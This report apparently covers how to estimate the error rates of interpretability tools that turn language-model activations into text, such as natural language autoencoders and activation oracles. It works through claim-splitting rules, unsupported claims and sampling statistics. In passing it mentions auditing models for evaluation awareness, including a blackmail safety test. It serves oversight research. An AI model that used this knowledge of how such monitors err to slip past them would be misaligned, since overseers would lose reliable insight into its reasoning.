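# Using checkable claims to estimate the error rate of uncheckable interpretability explanations

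## What do these explanations claim, and which claims can be checked?

For every token (a word or a piece of one) that a large language model reads, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, that represents the model's internal state at that point. Activations hold information that may never reach the model's written output, so they interest anyone who wants to know why a model did something or whether it recognized that it was being tested. People can't read activations directly, so several groups have trained language models to take an activation as input and write about it in English. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses the term "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text.

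Explanations contain claims about the text the model was processing and claims about the model itself. Anyone with the text can check "This is a poem about a carrot", but not "The model is planning to rhyme on 'rabbit'". Many of the checkable claims are wrong, and whether their error rate is a good guide to the error rate of the uncheckable claims depends on assumptions that people seldom state.

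Anthropic has already used one kind of reader to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Its interpretability team considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

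### The natural language autoencoder

Training a model to read activations is difficult because there is no dataset of activations paired with correct English descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with two models, which together form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it.

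The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to understand. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the embedding of one placeholder token in this prompt (the numbers that normally represent the token when it enters the network) with the rescaled activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the snippets inside its own fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

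An untrained copy used as the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word's embedding. The researchers therefore start with supervised training, called the warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token of each. They prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize each passage by describing what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

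After that the summaries drop out and reinforcement learning takes over. For an activation h, the verbalizer writes an explanation z, the reconstructor turns z into a guess AR(z), and the explanation earns the reward

−‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between guess and original with its sign reversed. Training makes high-reward explanations more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile improves by ordinary regression on whatever the verbalizer currently writes. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the prose style of the warm start.

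Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is the average over many activations, and h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of what it would be from always guessing the mean. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the evaluated NLAs.

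Every quantity in the objective is a distance between vectors, so training favors true sentences only to the extent that they help the reconstructor more than false ones do. Even the text's legibility comes from the warm start and the style penalty. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. A high FVE shows that an NLA's text is useful to its own reconstructor, but it doesn't show that any given sentence is correct.

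### The activation oracle

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) uses supervised training, with questions whose answers the trainers already know. An activation oracle is a single model, usually a fine-tuned copy of the target, that receives activations together with a question and writes an answer. The program adds the activations to the oracle's internal state at placeholder tokens in an early layer. The method has no reconstructor or reconstruction score.

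These questions come from three sources. Some are about a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. For example, the oracle might have to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" with "Formal and professional" because the system prompt told the target model to adopt that tone. Others are yes/no questions adapted from seven classification tasks, such as whether a passage expresses positive sentiment. The rest ask the oracle to produce the text that came just before or just after the activation. This last task needs no hand-made labels, so trainers can generate as many examples as they like.

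In each case the trainers can check the answer against a text they have. Users then ask the oracle questions whose answers can't be checked against any text. In one test, the experimenters trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, then asked the oracle for the word. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles can recover this sort of information, which was added by fine-tuning and appears nowhere in the input. They could score the answers because they knew what the fine-tuning had added.

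Anthropic warns in its account of the method that an oracle may draw a conclusion the target model has not drawn. This warning applies to any reader that contains a capable language model. Suppose the target model has registered several facts about a user but has not put them together. An oracle trained to predict demographics might combine them itself and answer that the model takes the user to be Irish. Even if the user is Irish, the answer would be false as a report about the target model. Later work has tried to improve the training recipe, and the test suite in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) specifically measures vagueness and the invention of specific but unsupported details about a model's reasoning.

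The main difference here between the two kinds of reader is who picks the topic. An NLA describes whatever its training led it to describe, while an oracle answers the user's question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two example questions, "What language is this text in?" and "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" The first is about the text and the second is about the model, so the mix of checkable and uncheckable statements from an oracle depends largely on what its users ask. An oracle that gets nothing from the activation can also use the question itself to produce a plausible answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give unprompted statements more weight as evidence.

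### One explanation, claim by claim

The best-known NLA explanation concerns a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model finished with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They applied the NLA to the activation at the line break after "grab it,", before the word "rabbit" had appeared. The explanation has five snippets.

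| Words in the explanation | Kind of claim | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|
| "poem structure" | about the given text | True |
| "Limerick" | about the given text | False; it is a couplet |
| a "Foolish poetry!" header | about the given text | False, though the prompt does open with a label, "A rhyming couplet:" |
| "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." | about the given text | False; nothing like it is there |
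| "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it" | about the given text | False as a quotation, fair as a paraphrase |
| verse "likely about a rabbit character" | prediction of the next text | Half right; a rabbit comes, but only as a comparison |
| next line like "Because that's what rabbits do" | prediction of the next text | Wrong line, right animal |
| Final token "rabbit" followed by a line break | mixed | The line break is there and the rabbit is not |

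A statement about the text the model was given is a context claim. A statement about what the model represents, plans, believes or does internally is a computation claim. What is striking about this famous example is that, as published, it contains no plain computation claim at all. None of the five snippets mentions a model or a plan. The explanation describes a text, much of it nonexistent, and guesses at how the text will go on. The claim that Opus 4.6 "represents a plan" to end on "rabbit" belongs to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who inferred it from the way rabbits keep turning up before the couplet has one. (They then tested the inference by editing the explanation and steering the model with the result.)

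The claim in the last row of the table is false as a description of the prompt, but it could be a garbled report of a word the model was preparing to output. A grader with a copy of the prompt would mark it as an error, even though it might be the most informative item in the explanation.

Other explanations make computation claims openly. In a safety test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined, the NLA produced the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". But much of what auditors care about mixes context and computation claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted explanations that showed awareness of being evaluated, they included "Consistent with swebench task format", from a transcript of the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Read literally, this is a true context claim. The researchers use it as evidence for a computation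 claim, that the model had recognized the benchmark, which the transcript cannot confirm. They found it hard to write a grader that separated references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the finished grader 97 percent of the time. This shows that people and the grader can agree on which explanations mention a test, but it doesn't measure how often the model had noticed one.

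A mixed claim can also be unsupported as a description of the text but right about the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the NLA explanations kept referring to Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it. These references seem to have been right about the model, which went on to reply in Russian. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired English translations of foreign prompts with replies in the original language.

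Other authors draw the line in slightly different places. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, separate clauses that identify a state from clauses that characterize it. Their example is an explanation on which a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The clause about the words identifies the state, while the clause about softening characterizes it by assigning it a job. They class claims about the input text as identifying. Denamganaï sorts claims by what settles their truth, into "transcript-level" and "processing-level" truths. These schemes classify the clear cases the same way, but all of them leave some mixed cases, and anyone who wants to count errors needs a rule for those. The cleanest rule is to split a mixed claim into its two readings and give each its own verdict, even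 if one verdict is "unknown".

### Checkable against what?

To check a claim is to compare it with a reference standard, which is the best available determination of whether the claim is true. For a context claim, the standard is the text. Comparison with the text is nearly decisive for a quotation, but a description such as "simple children's verse", which also occurs in the couplet explanation, requires a judgment, and in practice another language model usually makes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from each explanation and judge them, and they note that it sometimes puts a claim in the wrong category.

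The standard for judging a claim can affect the measured error rate more than the quality of the judge does. The couplet explanation contains seven quotations of two or more words that it presents as already part of the text, not counting one that may be a guess at the ending. Judges who make no mistakes will mark all seven false if the rule requires the exact words, for an error rate of 100 percent. If the rule accepts any quotation in which somebody seizes a carrot, they will mark three false, for an error rate of 43 percent.

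Predictions can also be checked, either against the target model's own continuation or, for a passage from a book or web page, against what the human author wrote next. If a reader correctly reports the model's mistaken expectation, its prediction will look right against the model's continuation but wrong against the author's text. Predictions should therefore be counted separately.

Some computation claims are checkable too. An experimenter may have planted the fact in question, as with the secret word, or may be able to intervene and measure the effect. Denamganaï tests whether a hint in a prompt caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by running the model again without the hint. Claims checked in either way are tested computation claims, and they are the closest available evidence about the claims that can't be checked. They are scarce, because production models have no planted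 secrets to check against, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that a model's true belief about whether it is being evaluated is unobservable. The remaining computation claims, a large class, are untested computation claims.

### The inference and its three versions

Fix a reader, a target model, a collection of texts and a rule for cutting explanations into single claims. Two numbers then have a definite meaning:

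e_C = the share of context claims that are false

e_U = the share of untested computation claims that are false

A researcher can estimate e_C by checking a sample of claims. Untested computation claims have no verdicts, so e_U has to be inferred from other evidence. Both rates depend on the whole setup, not just the reader. They can change if the texts are different, or if a repeated falsehood is counted once instead of five times.

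Nobody expects to learn e_U exactly, so the realistic goal is a sound bound, meaning a limit that holds, at the stated confidence, in every situation consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 context claims and finds 300 false. In one situation, the reader describes the model's computation accurately but makes many errors about the text, and 5 percent of its untested computation claims are false. In another, it has no access to the model's reasoning and generates fluent guesses, and 95 percent of those claims are false. The 1,000 checked claims could be identical in both situations. Unless some assumption rules out one of them, the sound bounds on e_U are 0 and 1, and checking a million context claims would not tighten them.

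People who reason from e_C to e_U could have any of three conclusions in mind, and it matters a good deal which.

The strongest assumption is that e_U, the error rate of the uncheckable claims, equals e_C, the error rate of the checkable ones. Anyone who applies a single confabulation rate to everything a reader writes is assuming this. A confabulation is a fluent claim that is false or has no support. The two rates would be equal only if both kinds of error had the same causes in the same proportions, or if their differences happened to cancel.

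A more useful conclusion for an auditor would be that e_U is at most e_C. If this ceiling holds and a reader misdescribes the text 5 percent of the time, then its reports about the model's plans are right at least 95 percent of the time, and the auditor might act on them. If e_C were 60 percent, the ceiling would be of little use even if it held.

The cautious conclusion is that e_U, the error rate on uncheckable claims, is at least e_C, the error rate on checkable ones. If the reader makes many errors about the text, an auditor has reason to distrust what it writes about the model. But a low e_C doesn't justify trusting those claims, because e_U could be 90 percent even when e_C is 5 percent.

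These versions need different premises, and evidence against one can support another. If computation claims turned out to be false more often than context claims, that would refute the equality and ceiling versions but not the floor version.

Published discussions lean toward caution about the unverifiable claims, but the degree of caution is not always clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that, since the verifiable claims cannot be taken literally, it is "natural to have similar concerns" about the unverifiable ones. They do not commit to any version of this inference, and they state that their results on confabulation cover only claims about the input. Anthropic similarly writes in its announcement that the same kind of problem "could extend" to claims about internal reasoning.

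Blank and colleagues (2026) go a step further in *WorkspaceBench*, a benchmark for readers that report the intermediate variables of a model's computation. Denamganaï quotes their view that if a reader's verifiable claims are largely false, "we put low confidence on the trustworthiness of the unverifiable claims". This agrees with the floor in direction but doesn't give a number. Denamganaï's own inference is even weaker and easier to defend. Claims that can be checked against the conversation are the easy case, so an NLA that fails on them gives no reason to expect better on claims that have no outside check. On this view, a bad record on context claims removes a reason to trust the computation claims but does not by itself show that they are false.

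Šekrst and Geld explicitly propose the floor. They want anyone who relies on an NLA to report the confabulation rate for checkable claims and use it as a lower bound on the prior for uncheckable ones, where the prior is the probability of error assigned to a claim before looking at any evidence specific to it. For a claim drawn at random from the untested ones, that probability is e_U, so the proposal amounts to e_U ≥ e_C. They caution that the rate is "at best a lower bound", because claims about processing are harder to verify than claims about context, and because nothing guarantees that the verbalizer confabulates at the same rate on both.

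The caveat means that checkable and uncheckable claims need not have equal error rates, but it does not show that the checkable rate is a lower bound for the uncheckable one. How hard a claim is to verify depends on the people trying to verify it, and does not tell us how often such claims are false. Uncheckable claims could therefore be wrong less often than checkable ones. The couplet is a small example, since all seven quotations were wrong by the strict standard but the inference about the rabbit held up.

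## How often are the checkable claims wrong?

In most published counts, more than half of the checkable claims are wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76 and 93 percent of the checkable claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. Some other measurements are much lower. The rates vary partly because the readers differ in accuracy and partly because each group counts differently.

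### From an explanation to an error rate

The usual procedure comes from research on factual errors in long chatbot answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and check every fact against a chosen knowledge source. The score of an answer y is

f(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) / (all facts in y)

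and a model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responds to. One minus the score is an error rate. The score ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by saying less.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, states that the formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Explanations of activations often break the first assumption, because people can disagree about whether the source supports a description such as "simple children's verse". Under the second assumption, a slightly wrong genre label counts as much as an invented quotation.

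FActScore also treats everything in an answer as checkable. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an answer about beetroot that compares a red pigment to a superhero cape. A method that extracts this comparison as a claim will find no evidence for it and lower the score. VeriScore keeps only claims about events or states that someone could check against a reliable outside source, and drops opinions, advice and hypotheticals. It then labels each remaining claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

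Researchers who study readers have adapted these steps to check claims against the text the target model had read, instead of Wikipedia or a search engine. Suppose the text is "The ferry from Oban leaves at nine" and the explanation is "About a ferry from a Scottish port. Written by a harbor clerk. The ferry leaves at ten. The model expects an arrival time next." A language model might split the explanation into five claims and judge them as follows.

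| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The text is about a ferry | Supported |
| The ferry leaves from a Scottish port | Supported, because Oban is in Scotland |
| A harbor clerk wrote the text | Unsupported |
| The ferry leaves at ten | Contradicted |
| The model expects an arrival time next | Not assessed |

The error rate excludes the claim about the model because that claim can't be checked against the text. The text supports two of the other four claims, so the error rate is 50 percent if unsupported claims count as errors.

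### The released autoencoders

Lek and colleagues follow this procedure closely. Their judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the source text and the explanation, splits the explanation into distinct claims and gives each one of the four labels in the table above. A claim is supported if it appears in the text or follows reasonably from it, and contradicted if it is incompatible with something in the text. The judge has to quote the exact evidence for either verdict. Predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation are labeled "not assessed" and aren't counted.

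They compute two rates from the labels. Assertion risk is the share of assessed claims that are unsupported or contradicted. Confabulated token coverage is the share of the explanation's tokens that the unsupported or contradicted claims occupy.

The texts come from 12 classification tasks with 112 examples each, and the NLA reads the activation at the last token of each text. Lek and colleagues used the four released NLAs and three they trained themselves with the original recipe. From each of their three training runs, they took the late checkpoint whose explanations were most useful, not the one with the fewest errors.

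| Target model | NLA | Assertion risk | Token coverage | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | released | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | released | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | released | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | released | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | rerun | 83.7% | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | rerun | 77.8% | 44.2% | 84.2% |
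| Apertus-v1.5-8B | rerun | 81.3% | 41.5% | 77.5% |

With 1,344 texts per NLA, random sampling should shift these rates by only about two percentage points either way. Among the released NLAs, those for the two largest target models have the lowest assertion risk, but four NLAs are too few to show that size is the reason.

The classification column comes from a separate test in which the judge sees only the explanation and answers a multiple-choice question about the text, such as what its topic is, what tense it uses or whether it contains a certain name. For the released NLAs, the judge is right 79 to 86 percent of the time, but some questions have only two options, so guessing would also do fairly well. In a harder test, the judge picks the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. With the released NLAs it is right 97 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.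 The judge can therefore identify texts from their explanations very well, even though at least three quarters of the claims fail.

False claims can still carry information about the text. In one of the examples, the source text is "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation gives the man's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names contradict the source and each other. But a person who saw only the explanation would learn that the text reveals somebody's real name, and the invented surnames share the letters "ell" with Grizzell.

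Lek and colleagues also checked that this information goes beyond the general topic. They paired each text with a similar one that calls for a different answer to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" call for different answers to "Who lent the book?" Without an explanation, the judge gives the two answers equal probability, so a perfect explanation would roughly double the probability of the right answer. Late in training, the explanations raised that probability by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, averaged on a log scale.

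### Claude models and activation oracles

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured errors in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text like that used for pretraining, and their judge also graded each claim's specificity. They describe the rate of false claims as "substantial". Zhang and Turner (2026) quote the underlying figures in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*: 64 percent of claims about a text's theme are true, compared with 28 percent of claims about a named entity and 24 percent of claims about a detail. The error rates are therefore 36, 72 and 76 percent.

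The overall error rate depends on the mix of claim types. It would be 55 percent if half the claims were thematic and the rest were split evenly between entities and details, and about 65 percent if only a quarter were thematic. A reader could therefore lower its e_C by making a larger share of its claims about themes, without describing entities or details more accurately.

Zhang and Turner also trained their own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, on a smaller dataset than Anthropic's. They took explanations for 1,000 texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 break them into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1. They told the judge to be lenient with partial credit and to skip any claim whose truth it couldn't determine. The finished NLA's claims were rated 7.6 percent plausible, or 92.4 percent implausible, which is very close to the 92.6 percent that Lek and colleagues found for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The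 match is partly luck, because the training data, texts, judges and scoring rules all differed, and Lek and colleagues' own rerun for the same target model came out nine points lower.

For activation oracles, the closest published figure to an error rate is the hallucination score in AObench, the test suite from *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The score reached 84.6 percent with the full set of improvements, up from 68.8 percent at an earlier step. Higher is better, but a score of 84.6 percent doesn't necessarily mean that about 15 percent of an oracle's claims are false.

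Reading the score as an error rate would be a mistake, because it is a normalized average of results on four tasks, not a share of claims. One task checks whether the oracle is obviously making things up, given the context the activation came from. The other three ask it to identify the domain of a problem, detect that the target model lacks a key piece of information, and predict a number involved in a calculation. Only the first resembles claim checking, and the missing-information task concerns a gap the target model has not recognized. The average therefore mixes facts about the text with facts about the model, so e_C can't be recovered from it.

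Specific answers also make errors easier to catch. AObench reports that hallucination increased at first after a switch to a better set of training conversations. It attributes the increase to the oracle making more specific claims, which a judge can more easily mark as wrong.

Oracles are also sensitive to how a question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. In a test involving a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained the assistant's answer with an unrelated story about memorable brand names. A published e_C for an oracle would have to include the exact questions used to measure it.

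### The choice of denominator

The ferry explanation has an error rate of 50 percent under the rule that defines assertion risk. Other reasonable rules give very different results for the same 24 words.

| Counting rule | Errors | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only contradicted claims are errors | 1 claim | 4 claims | 25% |
| "A ferry from a Scottish port" becomes four claims | 2 claims | 6 claims | 33% |
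| Count words instead of claims | 10 words | 24 words | 42% |
| Assertion risk | 2 claims | 4 claims | 50% |
| "A ferry from a Scottish port" stays one claim | 2 claims | 3 claims | 67% |
| Explanations with at least one error | 1 explanation | 1 explanation | 100% |

How to split text into claims is the least visible of these choices. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that the pursuit of atomic claims "lacks a clear endpoint". The sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides naturally into one claim per state, but it can be split further, even down to "California exists". Such trivial claims are almost always true, so including them lowers the measured error rate.

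Splitting can also multiply an error. Song and colleagues found that one extraction method turned a single statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the building were not a museum, one mistake would count three times. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) adds that a splitter can insert claims that are missing from the original text, or drop some of its claims. Two groups that split the same explanations differently could therefore report different error rates, even if both judged every claim correctly.

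Counting tokens avoids part of this problem, because splitting a sentence into more claims doesn't make it longer. But token coverage gives more weight to long claims, and it divides by the length of the whole explanation, including predictions and other material the judge didn't assess. The choice between claims and tokens can reverse a ranking. In Lek and colleagues' results, the NLA for Apertus has a higher assertion risk than the released NLA for Gemma-3-27B (81.3 versus 76.3 percent) but a lower token coverage (41.5 versus 55.4 percent).

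The error rate also depends on how claims are averaged. Suppose one explanation makes two claims, both true, and another makes ten, of which eight are false. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. Averaging the two explanations' own error rates, 0 and 80 percent, gives 40 percent. FActScore averages over answers in this second way. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) likewise defines claim accuracy separately for each explanation. In this report, e_C is the pooled rate, so explanations that make more claims have more influence on it.

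The share of explanations with at least one error matters to anyone who wants to rely on a whole explanation, and it rises quickly with length. If each claim had a 30 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, 94 percent of explanations with eight claims would contain an error. For NLAs with error rates like those above, the share would be close to 100 percent, so it would hardly distinguish one NLA from another.

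None of these rules is the correct one, but to compare e_C with e_U we must apply the same rule to both. If a splitter breaks descriptions of the text into many small claims but leaves "The model is planning to deceive the user" whole, the two rates will differ even when the reader is equally reliable on both subjects.

### Unsupported claims

Assertion risk treats unsupported and contradicted claims alike, but a lack of support is weaker evidence of error. How much weaker depends on the claim. A quotation that appears nowhere in the text is false, but if an explanation says a harbor clerk wrote the text, the text may not show whether that is true.

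Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from chatbot answers against search results. The evidence supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.8 percent and left about 42 percent undecided. The error rate was therefore between 3 and 45 percent, depending on how many of the undecided claims were false, and they write that it is hard to decide whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination. The range should be narrower for readers, because the judge has the complete text instead of a few search results. But Lek and colleagues report only the combined share of unsupported and contradicted claims, so how wide the range is for NLAs is unknown.

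Some unsupported claims are probably correct. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts, old books and student essays, and removed every document that stated or directly implied the author's age, the period of writing or the author's native language, respectively. They then asked Qwen3-8B for the missing fact in 32 different wordings, giving it either the document or an NLA's explanations of Qwen3-8B's activations on that document. It answered more accurately from the explanations with almost every wording. A judge that has to quote evidence from one of these essays would probably mark "written by a Japanese student" as unsupported, even if the claim were true and the NLA had drawn it from the activation.

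A contradicted claim, such as the stray "rabbit" in the couplet explanation, may still be right about the activation. Zhang and Turner have no ground truth about the underlying computation, so they call claims "plausible" or "implausible".

An example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is hard to classify. The NLA's output included the claim that a text about Korean historical records referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text never mentions. This is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, the best-known records of that kind. The claim is false about the text, but a model processing a text about Korean court records could well have represented the Annals internally.

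Since e_C concerns the text, errors about the activation don't enter into it. But the unsupported claims still leave its value uncertain. Let C be the share of checked claims that contradict the text and U the share that are unsupported. If the judge makes no mistakes, every contradicted claim is false, every supported claim is true, and an unsupported claim may be either. Therefore

C ≤ e_C ≤ C + U

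Suppose that out of 100 claims, 20 are supported, 30 contradicted and 50 unsupported. Then e_C lies between 30 and 80 percent. Another option is to drop the unsupported claims, much as Bazzani and Mossing leave out any claim that their judge grades neither correct nor incorrect. That gives 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, which equals e_C only if the unsupported claims are false at the same rate as the others. Nobody has been able to check whether they are.

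Using e_C as a ceiling on e_U requires the upper end of the range, 80 percent in this example, because the unsupported claims may all be false. Using it as a floor requires the lower end, 30 percent, because they may all be true. Assertion risk is the upper end, so the rates of 76 to 93 percent for the released NLAs can't serve as the floor that Šekrst and Geld propose unless someone first establishes how many of those claims are false.

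## When does a checked sample speak for the unchecked rest?

An NLA can write an explanation for every token of a transcript, so one long conversation can yield thousands of context claims, and nobody checks them all carefully. The claims that researchers check against the reference standard form a validation subsample. Whether its error rate holds for the unchecked claims depends mainly on how the researchers chose which ones to check.

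Statisticians studied this problem long before language models existed. In double sampling, a cheap but fallible device classifies every unit, and an expensive, accurate one classifies only a subsample. Medical researchers face the same problem when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the most general treatment, setting out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused some values to be missing. Here, the missing values are the verdicts on the unchecked claims. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) reports that before 1976 analysts commonly assumed values were missing completely at random.

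Suppose for now that every verdict is correct, since a judge's own mistakes need a separate correction.

### Random checking

Number the context claims from 1 to N, and let yᵢ be 1 if claim i is false and 0 if it is true. The error rate is

e_C = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

A researcher draws n of the claims at random, so each claim has the same chance, n/N, of landing in the sample. Averaged over all the samples that the draw could have produced, the share of false claims in the sample is

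(1/n) Σ (n/N) yᵢ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ = e_C

With four claims, one of them false, there are six possible samples of two. Three contain the false claim and give an estimate of 50 percent, and the other three give 0 percent. The six estimates average 25 percent, the true rate.

The derivation uses no information about the claims, such as their length or why the reader made its errors, because the random draw alone justifies the estimate. A researcher who instead checks the first 100 claims in a file has to argue that later claims have a similar error rate. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models make more errors later in an output, but found no systematic increase in its own data.

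Any single sample will still miss the true rate by some amount. If p is the share of false claims among n checked ones, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 40 false claims in 100, it runs from about 31 to 50 percent. With 160 false claims in 400 it would run from 35 to 45 percent. The total number of claims hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 100 random claims reveal about as much about a million claims as about 10,000.

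### Claims from the same explanation

That interval assumes 100 independent draws. In practice it is easier to pick a few explanations and check every claim in them, but errors within an explanation tend to occur together. The NLA that misread Jonn Hart's real name produced three invented names, so one misreading led to several false claims.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the verdicts within one explanation are. It is 0 if two claims from the same explanation are no more alike than two claims from different ones, and 1 if all the claims in an explanation share the same verdict. If each explanation contributes m claims, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

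design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to AI evaluations and divides the number of observations by the result to get an effective sample size. With 10 claims from each of 10 explanations and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 claims carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. If 40 of the 100 are false, the estimated error rate is still 40 percent, but the interval widens to about 24 to 59 percent.

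A correlation of 0.3 is plausible for this kind of data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors that ignore the grouping of benchmark questions with ones that allow for it. MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and allowing for these groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05, implying a ρ of roughly 0.5. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10. Several questions about one passage are a fair analogy for several claims about one text, but anyone who reports an interval for e_C should estimate the correlation from their own verdicts.

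Even the range of 24 to 59 percent may be too narrow, because ten explanations are very few. The red-teaming paper calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and prefers a model in which the error rate varies between groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which covers evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, notes that the Wilson interval also assumes independent observations. It found no readily available non-Bayesian method for small clustered samples.

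A single explanation may also be too small a unit to treat as independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that some claims in the final token's explanation had already appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens. Because explanations of neighboring tokens can overlap in this way, it is safer to treat all the explanations of one text as a single cluster.

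A researcher can avoid most of the problem by taking one random claim from each of 100 explanations of different texts. But a claim's chance of selection then depends on how many claims its explanation makes. It is one in two if the explanation makes two claims and one in ten if it makes ten.

### Checking that depends on recorded features

Claims can have unequal chances of being checked without biasing the estimate, as long as the researcher knows those chances and corrects for them. In the earlier example, one explanation has two claims, both true, and another has ten, eight of them false. Checking one random claim from each gives an error rate of 40 percent on average, while the pooled rate is 67 percent. The researcher can recover the pooled rate, on average, by weighting each checked claim by the number of claims in its explanation, which is two for the first and ten for the second.

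The general rule is to weight each checked claim by one over its chance of being checked. Let xᵢ stand for the recorded features of claim i, such as its specificity or the length of its explanation, and π(xᵢ) for the chance that a claim with those features gets a check. The weighted estimate is

ê = (1/N) Σ yᵢ / π(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the checked claims only. A false claim adds 1/π(xᵢ) to the sum if it is in the sample, which happens with probability π(xᵢ), and adds nothing otherwise. On average it adds exactly 1. A true claim always adds 0, so the sum equals, on average, the number of false claims among all N.

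Suppose a reader makes 1,000 context claims, 800 about specific details and 200 about themes, and a researcher checks 50 of each.

| | Specific | Thematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Checked claims | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| False among the checked | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Chance of a check | 1 in 16 | 1 in 4 | |
| False claims after weighting | 25 × 16 = 400 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 420 |

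The unweighted error rate is 30 percent and the weighted rate is 42 percent. The unweighted rate is too low because thematic claims, which are more often true, make up half the sample but only a fifth of the population.

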